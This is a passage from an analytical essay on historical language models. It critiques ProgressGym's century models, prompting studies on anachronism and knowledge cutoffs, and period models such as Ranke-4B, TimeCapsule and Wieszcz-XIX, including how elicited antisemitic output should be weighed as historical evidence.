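In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues compared the century models by giving the cosine similarity between every pair. On worldviews, models further apart in time were mostly less alike, as one would hope if values drifted gradually. On the moral foundations, similarity was high for every pair, and even the thirteenth-century and twenty-first-century models had similar scores.

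The group explains this by saying that some basic parts of morality have been fairly stable throughout history. That may be true, since medieval and modern writers alike condemn cruelty and treachery, but nine lightly altered copies of Llama 3 would produce the same grid whether or not morality had been stable. The group later trained a second set of models, hoping to capture historical values better, and compared them with the ordinary chat version of Llama 3. This is the right control, because a medieval model should be further from a modern chatbot than from the models of neighbouring centuries.

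ProgressGym concludes that its results "suggest limited ability" of the models to reflect historical value trends, and it aims to do better in later versions.

In one sample answer, the 70B model for the thirteenth century describes the relation between God and the King as one of "sovereignty and authority", with the King accountable to God. The twenty-first-century model's answer to the same question begins with a statement that the relation varies with cultural and religious context. So the training did make a difference, in a believable direction. But the medieval answer also mentions what people often believe "in many monarchies", which is how a modern encyclopedia describes other people's beliefs, whereas a thirteenth-century theologian would more likely have told the King his duty.

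### Why the centuries came out so alike

The most likely cause is that Llama 3 had already learned modern language and modern opinion before it saw any of the century texts. Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, tested this with the same 8B base model. They fine-tuned it on five sets of books from 1750 to 1940, with 10 million tokens in each, and also trained small models from scratch on the same books. Then they took example sentences from the Oxford English Dictionary, which dates each sense of a word, and removed a word near the end. A model succeeded if the missing word was among its top 100 guesses. The leakage score is

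success rate on senses newer than the model's period / success rate on older senses

The division adjusts for fluency, since a more fluent model guesses better at everything. Even so, the fine-tuned models scored higher than those trained from scratch. In a sentence that used "pound" in a car-related sense, the fine-tuned model for 1750–1820 ranked the word as most likely, while the model trained from scratch ranked it as very unlikely. The models trained from scratch sometimes guessed a later sense too, but usually from a clue in the sentence, such as "gold" before "silver".

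This is good evidence that fine-tuning leaves later knowledge in place, though it concerns word meanings and not morals. Fittschen and colleagues also used far less text than ProgressGym had for its best-supplied centuries, and they trained only a small set of added weights. Heavier training might overwrite more, but ProgressGym's training was probably still too light to do so. In ProgressGym's main settings, the size of each adjustment falls to about 10% of its maximum by a quarter of the way through training. Qiu and colleagues had searched for settings that carried over as much of the historical values as possible, so they may have reached the limit of the method.

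A shortage of text is a plausible cause for the early centuries. According to *ProgressGym-HistLlama3-70B-C013-pretrain*, the model page for the thirteenth century, the model trained on about 4,300 passages (some 34 steps of 128 passages each) and went through them four times. After the second pass, its predictions kept improving on those passages but got slightly worse on passages held back for testing, which usually means that a model is memorising. The model also predicted the held-back passages well from the start. After seven steps it gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 45%, probably because these much-copied books were already in Llama 3's training data from the web.

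But a shortage of text can't fully explain the similarity. If it were the main cause, the models for recent centuries, which had plenty of text, should have differed clearly from one another on the moral foundations, but they were also very similar. For some centuries, the group had more text than it could use under the 3-gigabyte limit.

The post-training data may also have made the models more alike. It consisted of about 3,000 exchanges that GPT-4 picked from three modern collections, Alpaca, LIMA and Dolly. GPT-4 had to choose exchanges that were "value-neutral", which the instructions define as what a person with any belief system could have said, and "timeless", meaning possible at any point in the past thousand years. This filtering removes modern opinions but leaves the modern style, including the even, impersonal tone of the answer about God and the King.

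The group noticed the effect. According to another model page, *ProgressGym-HistLlama3-8B-C021-instruct*, they took the final model from step 10 of a run of about 190 steps to limit the "erosion" of values learned from the century texts. By then the model had seen only about 640 exchanges, so post-training is unlikely to be the main cause. *A Language Model from 1913* describes a similar precaution for TypewriterLM, a model trained from scratch on pre-1913 text, whose developers kept its post-training light to limit drift from historical language. Both versions of each ProgressGym model are public, so anyone could test the effect by giving the questionnaire to each century's model before and after post-training and comparing how close together the centuries' answers are.

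The corpus is also 99.94% English by number of documents. This greatly narrows whose morality the models could represent, but it doesn't obviously explain why one English century resembles another. Translation might explain it, because translators put Aquinas and Snorri into the vocabulary of much later readers. Mistral's rewriting does something similar to early modern books. A researcher could measure the effect of the rewriting by training two copies of a model on the same century, one with the original spelling and wording and one with Mistral's version. Qiu and colleagues describe the lack of cultural diversity as a primary limitation, but they don't discuss how modernising the language may have changed the values in the texts.

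### A modern questionnaire for medieval texts

Even a perfect thirteenth-century model would have trouble with these questions. The group had GPT-4 remove items that required knowledge of a particular time, but this filter mostly catches references to objects and events. It kept the question about the student with the graded assignment, and another asking whether being a team player is more important than expressing oneself, which assumes that a person might put self-expression first.

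The answer options are a bigger problem. One question asks how to interpret a new scientific discovery about the origin of the universe, and it offers four readings, one for each worldview:

- evidence of God's purposeful creation
- a piece of a mechanical universe driven by chance
- an addition to humanity's diverse stories
- a step towards a reality "both immanent and transcendent"

Aquinas, who wrote half of the ten previewed entries, taught that God usually acts through natural causes, so he would have had no reason to treat a purposeful creation and a natural mechanism as rival answers. A model trained on his writing would still have to choose between them, and the program would record its choice as a leaning towards the traditional view. The number would reflect which modern option most resembles his prose rather than his own position.

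Some of the dimensions reverse their meaning in an earlier setting. "Do not deprive of pleasure" is one of the questionnaire's basic moral rules. But the corpus includes *The Lady Poverty*, filed under 1269, in which Saint Francis and his companions seek poverty as a lifelong companion. Someone who admired them might think it kind to take pleasures away. A low score on this dimension would look like indifference to other people's welfare, but it could come from a different idea of welfare.

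The questionnaire also can't measure moral concerns outside its 19 dimensions. Medieval moralists wrote at length about usury, heresy, fasting and the state of the soul at death. None of these has its own dimension, so a model's answers about usury could change completely without any visible change in its vector. A word-vector study that fixes its moral categories in the 1990s has the same limitation.

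In the group's defence, comparing nine centuries requires a common set of questions, and any set will suit some periods better than others. The group also tried to widen the set by having a language model play a person of a given time and write new questions, though the published instructions required each one to stay on the same theme as the example. The result may be good enough for an engineer testing whether a training method can track changing values, because that test depends little on how accurately the values represent the Middle Ages. A historian who reads the same vector as a record of medieval values needs far more accuracy.

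### Following, predicting and influencing

ProgressGym sets three tasks, in which each step covers a century. In Follow, an AI model trains on the preferences of each century's model in turn and is scored on how similar its value vector is to that model's. In Predict, it is scored on similarity to the value vectors of later centuries. In Coevolve, the AI and the simulated humans influence each other. The simulated humans train on the AI's answers as well as on the next century's, and the score depends on the values they end up with.

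The group tried two kinds of method. One retrains the AI on each new century's preferences, and the other projects preferences forward and trains on the projection. If one century's model preferred answer A (−1) and the next century's model preferred answer B (+1), a straight line through those values gives +3 for the century after, so the program puts the preference for B into the training data three times.

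The projections did not clearly outperform plain retraining. Plain retraining with DPO, a method that learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, had the best scores on Follow (7.03 out of 8) and Predict (31.7 out of 45). With DPO, the projections scored between 29.8 and 31.3 on Predict, the task they were designed for. On Coevolve, a projection scored slightly higher than plain retraining, 39.0 to 38.6 out of 45. All these runs used the 8B models, and some failed because repeated training broke the AI's ability to follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results "merely exploratory and far from conclusive".

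It is also hard to tell how good a score of 7.03 is. It corresponds to an average cosine of 0.88, but cosines between vectors of this kind have a high baseline. The results table doesn't include an AI that kept its starting values throughout, so we can't see how many points an AI would score without changing its values.

### When the century models are the answer key

The paper calls the century models "ground truth", meaning the correct answers the benchmark uses to score an AI. Any error in a century model therefore makes the scores wrong too. If the seventeenth-century model is mostly Llama 3 with some period vocabulary, an AI would get full marks for resembling Llama 3 and lose points for matching the real moral views of the seventeenth century.

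Leakage damages the Predict task the most. Predict is meant to test whether an AI given only the values of past centuries can anticipate later ones. But the thirteenth-century model started as a copy of a modern model, so the preferences the AI learns from probably already contain traces of the twenty-first century. If the AI is itself built on a modern model, it also has information about how values later changed. Either source could produce a good score without any foresight.

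The scoring rule for Predict and Coevolve also builds in a view of history, because being similar to a later century always scores at least as high as being equally similar to an earlier one. The program computes the AI's similarity to each century in order, replaces each value with the highest similarity found from that century onwards, and adds up the results. With similarities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 to three successive centuries, the score is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7. In the reverse order, it is 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.5.

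Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as strictly value-neutral, with no assumptions about the direction of progress. It is neutral in that nobody wrote a list of correct values into the program, but the rule treats whatever came later as better. If English writers of the seventeenth century accepted slavery more readily than those of the fifteenth, an AI that moved the same way could gain points for progress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an emerging consensus among philosophers on a more modest idea of progress as "merely possible, open-ended, local, and non-linear". A rule that fitted this idea would need a separate judgment about which changes were improvements, and people disagree about that.

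The paper's name for the century models, "human proxy", is also too strong. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* proposes a "validity ladder" that separates claims about texts, claims about the discourse of a period and claims about its population. Calling a model a human proxy is a claim about the population. The published checks hardly support even a claim about texts, because a tendency for models of neighbouring centuries to resemble each other doesn't show that any of them resembles the books of its own century. Comparing each model with held-out sermons and court records from its century would be a better check.

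Lock-in remains a concern in later research, which doesn't always use models of the past to study it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a mathematical model of N agents who keep updating their beliefs through an AI, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the degrees of trust between the people and the AI. The critical point is (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1. In simulations, beliefs settled on the truth when this product was 0.9, and on a false value in every run when it was 1.1. With 101 agents, trust of 0.1 in each direction is enough to reach the threshold. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind also used equations and simulations in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), and found a risk of lock-in when AI training doesn't adapt to changing values. These results don't depend on what people believed in past centuries, but they also can't show how real moral change happened.

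Historians have been more critical of the method. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* calls fine-tuned models "an inadequate solution at present" for historical research, though perhaps good enough when the only aim is to avoid a jarring style. Several model builders have since trained models from scratch instead. *Time Machine Experiments* lists four: TimeCapsuleLLM, TypewriterLM, GPT-1900 and Talkie.

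## Asking modern models to speak as the past

If instructions or a little fine-tuning could make a modern model answer as people in a past period would have, that would be far more convenient than pretraining a model on old books. Ted Underwood, Laura Nelson and Matthew Wilkens tested both methods in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* They wanted to study questions such as whether the New Woman novel, fiction about independent women, changed attitudes to marriage in the early twentieth century. A researcher could fine-tune one model with those novels and another without them, then compare their answers about marriage. The comparison means little if both models already reflect the marriage norms of the 2020s.

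### Continuing a page from 1913

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens took passages from books first published between 1905 and 1914 and had GPT-4o continue them. They gave the model each book's date and asked for at least 200 words in the same style. In some runs they supplied one example of period prose, and in others twenty. For comparison, they ran GPT-1914, a small model with 774 million parameters pretrained only on books from 1880 to 1914.

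People are poor at dating short passages, so a program did the first round of checking. The group fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on part of COHA, the genre-balanced American corpus, to estimate a passage's publication date. They then compared the distribution of estimated dates for the real books with the distribution for each model's continuations, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and at most 1.

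GPT-1914 scored 0.006, almost a perfect match. GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one example and 0.350 with twenty, and the program classified most of its continuations as twenty-first-century writing.

One passage, from 1913, breaks off as the author turns to the use of "cold light" in instantaneous photography. GPT-4o continued that cold light "has revolutionized the approach to capturing images" and went on to "wildlife and candid human photography". The author was introducing a new technique, but GPT-4o described it as one that had already changed photography. GPT-1914 wrote about collodion and gelatine plates, which suits the date, but it also wrote that the exposure "must not exceed one second at least".

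Prompting probably failed because twenty examples of Edwardian prose are very little compared with a training corpus of mostly recent text. Newer models do much better at this kind of writing. On *Chronologic*, a test of period writing, GPT-4o scores 26.0 for the passages it composes, and GPT-5.6, from summer 2026, scores 71.7.

### What the readers noticed

Underwood and colleagues next fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, on about 2,000 passages from the same decade, each paired with its true continuation. The divergence fell to 0.002, lower than GPT-1914's. This suggests a limitation of the test, because a model full of modern knowledge had beaten one that had never seen any. The program used in the test had only learned to estimate dates, which it could probably do from old-fashioned vocabulary and phrasing alone.

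So the group turned to human readers. They chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One was an encyclopedia entry on beri-beri, which writers of the time often blamed on a fungus and doctors now attribute to a poor diet. Others described places outside Europe and generalized about race. The group wrote a question to fit each passage and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the questions and answers. They made five versions so that each question could go to one that hadn't been trained on its answer.

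Three experts first judged whether each answer was plausible for a writer in 1914. They found this very hard and often had to look things up. They agreed 79% of the time, but after allowing for chance, their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect). Some of the difficulty lay in judging attitudes, such as, in the paper's words, "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?"

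In a second test, new experts tried to pick out the real passage from four unlabelled answers to a question. An expert guessing at random would choose each source 25% of the time.

| Source of the answer | Judged plausible for 1914 | Picked as the real passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 80% | 30% |
| Book of 1905–1914 | not rated | 56% |

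The readers clearly preferred the real passages. In the 128 cases where they chose either the real passage or the fine-tuned model's answer, they were right 65% of the time. Misleading them in the other 35% is a respectable result for a model fine-tuned on about 200 passages for $29.50.

The plausibility scores for the two prompted models are probably too generous. As many as 20% of answers, depending on the model, contained a disclaimer such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", and the group didn't lower the scores for these answers. The model had followed the instruction about the date by mentioning its later knowledge and setting it aside, which nobody writing in 1914 could have done.

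Readers could check things that the dating program couldn't, such as whether an answer gave the 1910 explanation of a disease, and they had a real passage for comparison. But the two tests also used different fine-tuned models. The program assessed continuations by a model trained on 2,000 ordinary passages, while the readers assessed answers about subjects chosen to expose modern thinking, from models trained on a tenth as many passages. These differences may explain some of the gap between the results.

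Underwood and colleagues concluded only "tentatively" that pretraining on period prose "may be required". The caution was justified because they had tried only a few simple alternatives. Those fell short, but the study didn't show that pretraining succeeds, since neither of its tests with human readers included GPT-1914, the model pretrained on period prose. GPT-1914 was also too small to match the other models for coherence.

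### Telling a model to forget

In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions can at least remove later facts. They were interested in forecasting, where a model may seem to predict share prices that it has already read about. They tested three models on three sets of questions, using prompts that said the model's memory ended on 31 December of a given year and that it must ignore anything later, even if it seemed obvious.

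| What the model had to forget | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A fact the question asks for (675 questions) | Are women allowed in Olympic shooting events, as of 1956? (No) | 82.5% |
| A new meaning of a word (303) | What does "TikTok" mean, as of about 2010? (The sound of a clock) | 70.0% |
| An event that affects the answer (689) | When will the Tokyo Olympics take place, as of 2018? (2020) | 19.2% |

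The rates are averages over the three models and two versions of the prompt. The figure for word meanings overstates how well the models did, because Gao and colleagues counted any shift, however small, towards the older definition as a success.

The Tokyo question is harder because it doesn't mention COVID-19, which the model must forget. The pandemic delayed the Games to 2021. A model can suppress everything it has learned about COVID-19 and still answer "2021", because it stores that date as a fact about the Games.

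Models that write out a chain of reasoning before answering did much better on this third set. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 72% of the questions with one prompt and 70% with the other, and OpenAI's o3 on 48% and 53%. But reasoning doesn't always help. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on a filtered version of the same set, where its baseline success rate was higher, at 50.5%. Adding "Let's think step by step" cut this to 25.1%, perhaps because the steps brought up later events. When the model had to state its cutoff and then recall relevant facts from before it, the rate rose to 66.4%. The best result for any of their three models was 71.2%.

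Llama 3.3 did not always keep to a knowledge cutoff, even when the questions were direct. Asai and colleagues asked it whether named historical events, such as battles, had ever occurred, and set the cutoff up to nine years before each event. The model kept to the cutoff 72% of the time with the plain instruction and 89.5% of the time with the improved one.

A moral opinion is more like the Tokyo question than the rule about Olympic shooting. A model can be told to answer as if the date of that rule hadn't arrived, but the belief that women *ought* to be allowed to compete and the modern acceptance of divorce have no single date. They grew out of many changes in law, work, religion and family life. To answer as a person of 1890, a model would have to undo the effects of all those changes, and even the best prompts still fail on about 30% of questions that depend on a single event.

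### Small models without the future

In tests by Fittschen and colleagues, fine-tuning left later word meanings in place, though it might do more than prompting to displace later ideas. The small models they trained from scratch were also better at telling the group's five periods apart. Each predicted text from its own period best and did steadily worse on text from further away in either direction. This pattern was much weaker in the fine-tuned models for the later periods. The fine-tuned models did better on a test of modern English grammar, scoring 81% to 84% for the later four periods, against 71% to 74% for the models trained from scratch. They were also much larger, with Llama's 8 billion weights compared with 345 million.

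One test sentence says that pigs had a disease "which the people called cholera", a sense of the word first recorded in 1837. The fine-tuned models ranked "cholera" between 11th and 19th as the missing last word in every period. The models trained from scratch ranked it 12th for 1750–1820 and outside the top 100 for 1910–1940, with uneven changes in between. The group attributes this to a change in meaning, as "cholera" once covered a range of stomach complaints in people and animals and later narrowed to one human infection. This is a single word, and the uneven changes don't fit that explanation neatly, but it shows how a fine-tuned model can hide a change in a concept by giving nearly the same answer for every period. The same could presumably happen with "duty" or "vice".

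Misdated books can leak later writing into any model with a knowledge cutoff, and they were a risk here too. Fittschen and colleagues used Llama 3.3 to estimate when each work was written. In a check on about 1,000 works, its estimates were within a year for 63% and within ten years for 81%.

### Modern norms in a period voice

All these tests concern style, facts or word meanings, which researchers can check against a dated text or a dictionary. Moral views are harder to check, but for the recent past researchers can use surveys repeated over several decades.

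*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) collected 10,360 cases in which a survey had asked the same question in the same country in two years between 1985 and 2022. The researchers gave six models the country, the year and the question, and asked what percentage of people would choose each answer. They dropped the quarter of questions on which each model did worst, to avoid penalizing a model for knowing little about a country.

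When opinion had shifted between two years, a model's predictions for both years were usually closer to the results from the same one. This happened in 80% to 87% of cases, depending on the model. Each prediction was closer to its own year's results in only 9% to 15% of cases. For example, Canadian views on abortion changed markedly between 1999 and 2022, but Llama 3.3 gave similar percentages for both years. When a shift was large, the models tended to get its direction right but underestimate its size.

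Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, found much the same with four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They compared the models' estimates for 40 countries with World Values Survey results since about 1999. The models captured only part of the change, showed change where there had been little, and rarely reproduced reversals, in which a country's values moved back toward where they had been. Missing reversals matters a good deal for history because it makes the past look like a steady approach to the present, an assumption a historian would want to test.

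Neither study asked the models to play a person from the past. Both studies also covered decades for which the survey results may be in the training data. There are no survey percentages from 1890 to learn from, so a model has even less information to correct its answers about that year.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 to speak as each of 15 characters, such as Charles Darwin or a generic Victorian spiritualist. The models gave the right identity 98% of the time. The researchers then inserted a claim as if the character had said it and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." When the claim was true and people of the period had accepted it, the models defended it 65% of the time. When people of the period had accepted a claim now known to be false, such as the existence of an ether that carries light,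 the models defended it only 14% of the time. They often withdrew the claim while still speaking in character.

A more intensive training method raised the second figure to 62%, but it required Sturgeon and colleagues to write a short description of each character's worldview and train the model to follow it. That is no use to a historian trying to find out what the worldview was. The study also left out religious claims and other claims that can't be proved false, so it doesn't show whether moral views give way as easily. They may well, because post-training shapes a model's moral replies at least as much as its factual ones.

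Suppose a researcher asks a modern model, playing a Boston schoolteacher of 1890, whether a wife may leave a cruel husband. An invented but typical answer might be:

> I hold marriage to be a sacred bond, and **I was raised to believe** that a wife's place is at her husband's side. Yet I could not condemn a woman who fled from cruelty, for she has **a right to her own happiness**. Society judges such women harshly, and I pray that **opinion will soften in time**.

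Hindsight probably shows in the words in bold. "I was raised to believe" attributes the teacher's conviction to upbringing, much as a modern observer would. The answer rests on the woman's "right to her own happiness", which most readers today accept, and never mentions scripture, the children or what she owes her husband. It also expresses the hope that opinion will soften, as it later did.

The answer contains no factual error for an expert to catch, and a program that estimates dates would probably accept the prose. Each phrase could have been written in 1890, when some reformers did defend divorce. The fault would only appear over many answers. If ninety out of a hundred simulated schoolteachers replied like this, a researcher could check the sermons, letters and advice columns of the time, and would very likely find a far smaller share of people who talked that way.

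## Ranke-4B, TimeCapsule and Wieszcz-XIX: period prejudice in models trained from scratch

Modern chatbots mostly avoid contemptuous statements about women, Jews or colonized peoples because their post-training discourages such statements. A model trained only on old text lacks this post-training, so it may freely produce the prejudices of its period. Historians of prejudice want this output, but they also need to know what it is evidence of. Three projects from 2025 and 2026, in English and Polish, can help answer this question.

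### Ranke-4B and its 1913 voice

In December 2025, Göttlich and colleagues announced Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion weights each. It is named after Leopold von Ranke, the German historian who wanted to show the past "as it actually was". The team collected 600 billion tokens of dated text and trained the models on 80 billion of them, with knowledge cutoffs at 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. A researcher could ask the 1913 and 1946 models the same question about empire or marriage and compare their answers. As with Google Books, the comparison would be informative only if the mix of sources stayed roughly the same.

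The project's description makes the strong claim that these models "don't roleplay; they embody their training data". In the team's example, the 1913 model answers a question about the gravest dangers to peace by naming tensions in the Balkans or the ambitions of Austria and Germany. Unlike a modern chatbot, it has no information about the First World War to leave out of its answer.

That is an advantage over prompting, but "embody" is too strong a word, for two reasons. The first is that chat training may have altered the model's moral judgments. According to readers on the forum Hacker News who had looked at the prerelease notes, the team used OpenAI's GPT-5 to teach Ranke-4B to converse. Göttlich and colleagues call their procedure "uncontaminated bootstrapping" and say it is meant to minimize interference with those judgments. It may well work, but checking would require the kind of before-and-after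 comparison that ProgressGym's public models allow.

The other reason is that "1913" is the cutoff for the training text, not the year it was all written. A model with this cutoff may have learned from books from 1820 as well as newspapers from 1912, and an opinion it gives on, say, flogging could come from either. The same forum readers reported that the team trained first on text up to 1900 and then on text from 1900 to 1913. This should make the answers reflect the later years more, though it's hard to say by how much.

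One of the published sample answers is about homosexual men. The question uses the plural, but the reply begins with "the homosexual man", which one reader found very old-fashioned. Another, who used to teach nineteenth-century history, thought the samples sounded like a Victorian writer, and a third found them tame compared with common opinions of the time. If the third reader is right, the chat training might be the cause, or the educated people who wrote the corpus texts might have been more guarded in print than most people were in speech, but there are too few samples to tell.

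Göttlich and colleagues warn that the models are not "perfect mirrors" of public opinion, because published text leans towards educated people and dominant views. This fits awkwardly with their invitation to imagine interviewing "thousands of educated individuals from 1913". If one model answers the same question a thousand times, all the answers come from a single blend of texts. Simulated samples of living Americans already cover the range of real people badly.

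So far the team has shown much less than it hopes to. In a report on their Zurich workshop, Göttlich and colleagues wrote that time-locked models "more reliably reproduce period-specific beliefs, uncertainties, and normative judgments", but they gave no figures for this. They presented the measurement of attitudes further back in time as a promise, and said they would publish their validation strategy soon. On Hacker News, Göttlich described one check, in which the team confirms during training that a model learns facts from before its cutoff and not facts from after it. This is a sensible test of knowledge, but it doesn't test whether the model condemns what people in 1913 condemned.

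Outsiders have had little chance to test the models. According to a summary on daily.dev, the team promised to release its training data, code and checkpoints (saved copies of the model), along with a "responsible access framework" meant to give scholars access while preventing misuse. In May 2026 the project's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, history-llms, still listed its collections as "None public yet". *A Language Model from 1913*, published in June, compares Talkie, GPT-1900 and several other period models but does not include Ranke-4B.

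### TimeCapsule's Victorians

Hayk Grigorian, by contrast, put everything from his hobby project online. *TIMECAPSULE* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026), presented at a conference on creativity in London in July 2026, describes the project's largest model, which has 1.2 billion weights. The corpus consists of 136,302 documents from 1800 to 1875, mostly British with some American material.

Parliamentary and legal papers make up 37% of the documents, periodicals 16%, and medical works, poetry and fiction about 7% each. Religious works account for less than 3%, which seems low for a society that printed so many sermons. Masculine pronouns outnumber feminine ones by five to one. Grigorian and Yaghoobian did not correct this imbalance because they considered it a true property of Victorian print. That may be right, but Parliament had no women members, so a corpus from the same society with fewer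 parliamentary papers would probably have a lower ratio.

They also report that the corpus mentions India almost as often as France, and take this as a sign of its imperial outlook. Their table calls for some caution, because it gives each place's share of all mentions, yet the shares of the ten places listed add up to about 161%.

The model predicts Victorian prose moderately well. *A Language Model from 1913* reports that the model scores 1.65 bits per byte on text from before its cutoff, while Talkie's base model scores 1.14 on text from before 1930. Bits per byte measures prediction error per byte, or roughly per character, and lower is better. The tests used different passages for the two models, so the gap is only a rough guide. Still, a model with this score has probably learned common associations better than rare ones.

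### The map of fifty words

Grigorian and Yaghoobian conclude that Victorian writing linked the idea of advancement to imperial rule and that modern writing has separated the two. This is the most important claim for moral history, and it rests on two-dimensional plots of word vectors. They chose fifty terms connected with civilization and empire and plotted their vectors from TimeCapsule. "Progress" landed close to "dominion", "conquest", "empire" and "missionary". In a second plot, from a modern BERT model, it landed near "improvement", "invention" and "machine".

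The conclusion is plausible, and plenty of historians would accept it without a model. But the map is weak evidence for it because of the way the program draws it. The method is t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding. For each word i, the program works out how likely every other word j is to count as its neighbour:

p(j | i) ∝ exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²)

Here x_i and x_j are the words' full vectors. The program then scatters the words on the page and computes a similar set of probabilities from their positions, this time proportional to 1/(1 + distance²). It moves the words a little at a time until the two sets agree as closely as possible.

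The program sets σ_i, the width of word i's neighbourhood, separately for each word, so that every word has about the same effective number of neighbours. The neighbourhood is narrow for a word in a crowded part of the space and wide for an isolated one. "Progress" would therefore have neighbours on the map even if none of the other 49 words were close to it. Separating true neighbours is also penalised heavily, while placing distant words side by side is penalised only lightly. A different random start can also produce a different layout.

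Suppose, using invented figures, that the cosine between "progress" and "dominion" is 0.31 in the full space and the cosine between "progress" and "improvement" is 0.30. A map could easily place "progress" among the imperial words because of this small difference, and a reader would see two clearly separate groups. Printing the cosines would prevent this misreading, but Grigorian and Yaghoobian don't give them for the fifty words.

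The choice of words also limits the result. If all fifty terms come from the discourse of empire, "progress" will have mostly imperial neighbours on the map. Its closest associates in the corpus could be words outside the list. For example, a House of Commons committee that wanted to stop for the day moved to "report progress", and a corpus full of parliamentary papers must contain that phrase many times. BERT is also a different kind of model with a different vocabulary, so the contrast between the maps may not be due to the century. A second TimeCapsule, built in the same way from modern parliamentary papers, periodicals and novels, would be a much better comparison.

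And closeness is no more a sign of approval here than it was with the older word vectors.

Another result in the paper has a simpler fault. The pair drew a line in each model's space from "nature" to "factory" and measured how far along it "time" falls. The score was 14.15 in TimeCapsule and 6.67 in BERT, which they read as an association 2.1 times as strong. They did the same with "value", which moved 11.5 units away from "virtue" and towards "commerce". These scores are lengths, and the vectors of two separately trained models can have very different typical lengths, so the scores can't be compared directly.

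### How much to read into an odd answer

Grigorian and Yaghoobian are most enthusiastic about the model's mistakes. When they prompted it with the word "computer", it produced a passage about a right lung that was "enlarged and hypertrophied" and full of pus. They attribute this to a chain of Victorian ideas, from computing to calculation, to statistics of births and deaths, to lung disease.

Nothing in the output confirms the middle of that chain. More than 10,000 of the documents are medical, and a small model given an unfamiliar word may just produce one of the common kinds of text in its corpus. Reading moral answers this way is a serious problem for a historian, because an ingenious reader can interpret almost any answer as evidence of how people thought at the time. The pair do warn that the model is "not a proxy for Victorian consciousness" and that its corpus under-represents the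 working class and the colonized.

An authentic sound doesn't help much either. In a small test, two English scholars sorted twenty paragraphs, half of them genuine Victorian prose and half written by the model. One scholar spotted every machine-written passage and the other missed four out of ten. Between them, they attributed the genuine passages to the machine 45% of the time, including passages by Dickens and Trollope. The second scholar accepted a generated paragraph on parish life because it was "Boring as hell". Two readers are too few for a reliable rate, but the result suggests that an expert's sense of what sounds authentic is not a good check on whether a model holds period views.

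### One prompt that names the subject and one that doesn't

The Polish project has the smallest models but the most useful evidence on prejudice. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918 and three models with 47, 107 and 349 million weights. Kocur, an independent researcher in Warsaw, trained all three on one rented graphics card for about $104.

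There was no Polish state for most of this period because Austria, Russia and Germany had divided the country. The Austro-Hungarian part accounts for 62% of the scanned documents, mainly from Kraków and Lwów. Nearly all are issues of periodicals. The Jagiellonian Library in Kraków supplied 79% of the text.

Kocur gave the two larger models the heading "Kwestya żydowska w Galicyi" ("The Jewish question in Galicia", the Austrian province around those two cities) and, separately, a neutral opening from the news pages. The paper includes all four continuations, which are summarized below.

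| Opening | 107-million model | 349-million model |
|---|---|---|
| "The Jewish question in Galicia" | A Jewish tavern-keeper as a "most dangerous enemy", who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office | Sober-looking figures on the schooling and numbers of Jews |
| "We are informed from Warsaw that" | An arrest, an appeal for money to feed the poor, and a joke that makes no sense | A birth, an art exhibition and a meeting of millers |

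The tavern-keeper was a stock figure of antisemitic writing at the time, so the smaller model has clearly learned a real feature of its sources. The larger model's continuation looks more respectable but is in some ways worse. It gives the number of foreign Jews in Galicia as about 700,000, then three lines later gives the total number of Jews there at one time as 82,000. It places 30% of these in the east of the province and 11% in the west, and doesn't account for the other 59%.

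The model has learned the style of a demographic article but not the facts. It did the same thing when Kocur asked when the Berlin Wall fell, answering that it fell in 1896, in a building collapse that killed a crown prince. Kocur may have made the problem with figures worse when he cleaned the scans. To remove garbled text, he dropped lines with too few alphabetic words, and those lines held 52% of all the digits in the material he checked. Many of the tables were lost, and much of the remaining text was prose about numbers. Even without this loss, a model this small would very likely have invented statistics.

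Neither prompt alone is enough to judge Polish newspapers by, since the first heading might make them seem steeped in antisemitism and the news opening might make them seem harmless. The heading is a political label that already treats Jews as a problem to be solved, although Zionists used it too. A model that continues it draws on the articles that came under such headings, so its output doesn't show how many other articles there were.

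Two imaginary archives each contain 1,000 newspaper items. In the first, 20 items have the heading and 15 of those are hostile to Jews. In the second, 200 have it and 150 of those are hostile. A good model of either archive would write something hostile after the heading about three times in four. A historian could not tell from the elicited text which archive it came from, even though hostile items under that heading make up 1.5% of the first archive and 15% of the second.

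It would be even weaker evidence about people. The 150 hostile columns in the second archive might be the work of a dozen writers on one weekly paper, or they might reflect what most of its readers had thought for years. So an elicited prejudice shows that the view was present in the texts in some form and that the model can express it. Other evidence is needed to establish how common the view was.

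The clean continuations are no better as evidence that hostility was absent. If one news item in five had been hostile, a single random continuation would still have been clean 80% of the time.

The same caution applies to Ranke-4B. Like the Polish heading, a direct question about homosexual men names the subject, so the model must generate text about a topic that most authors of 1913 never discussed in print.

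### Estimating how common a view was

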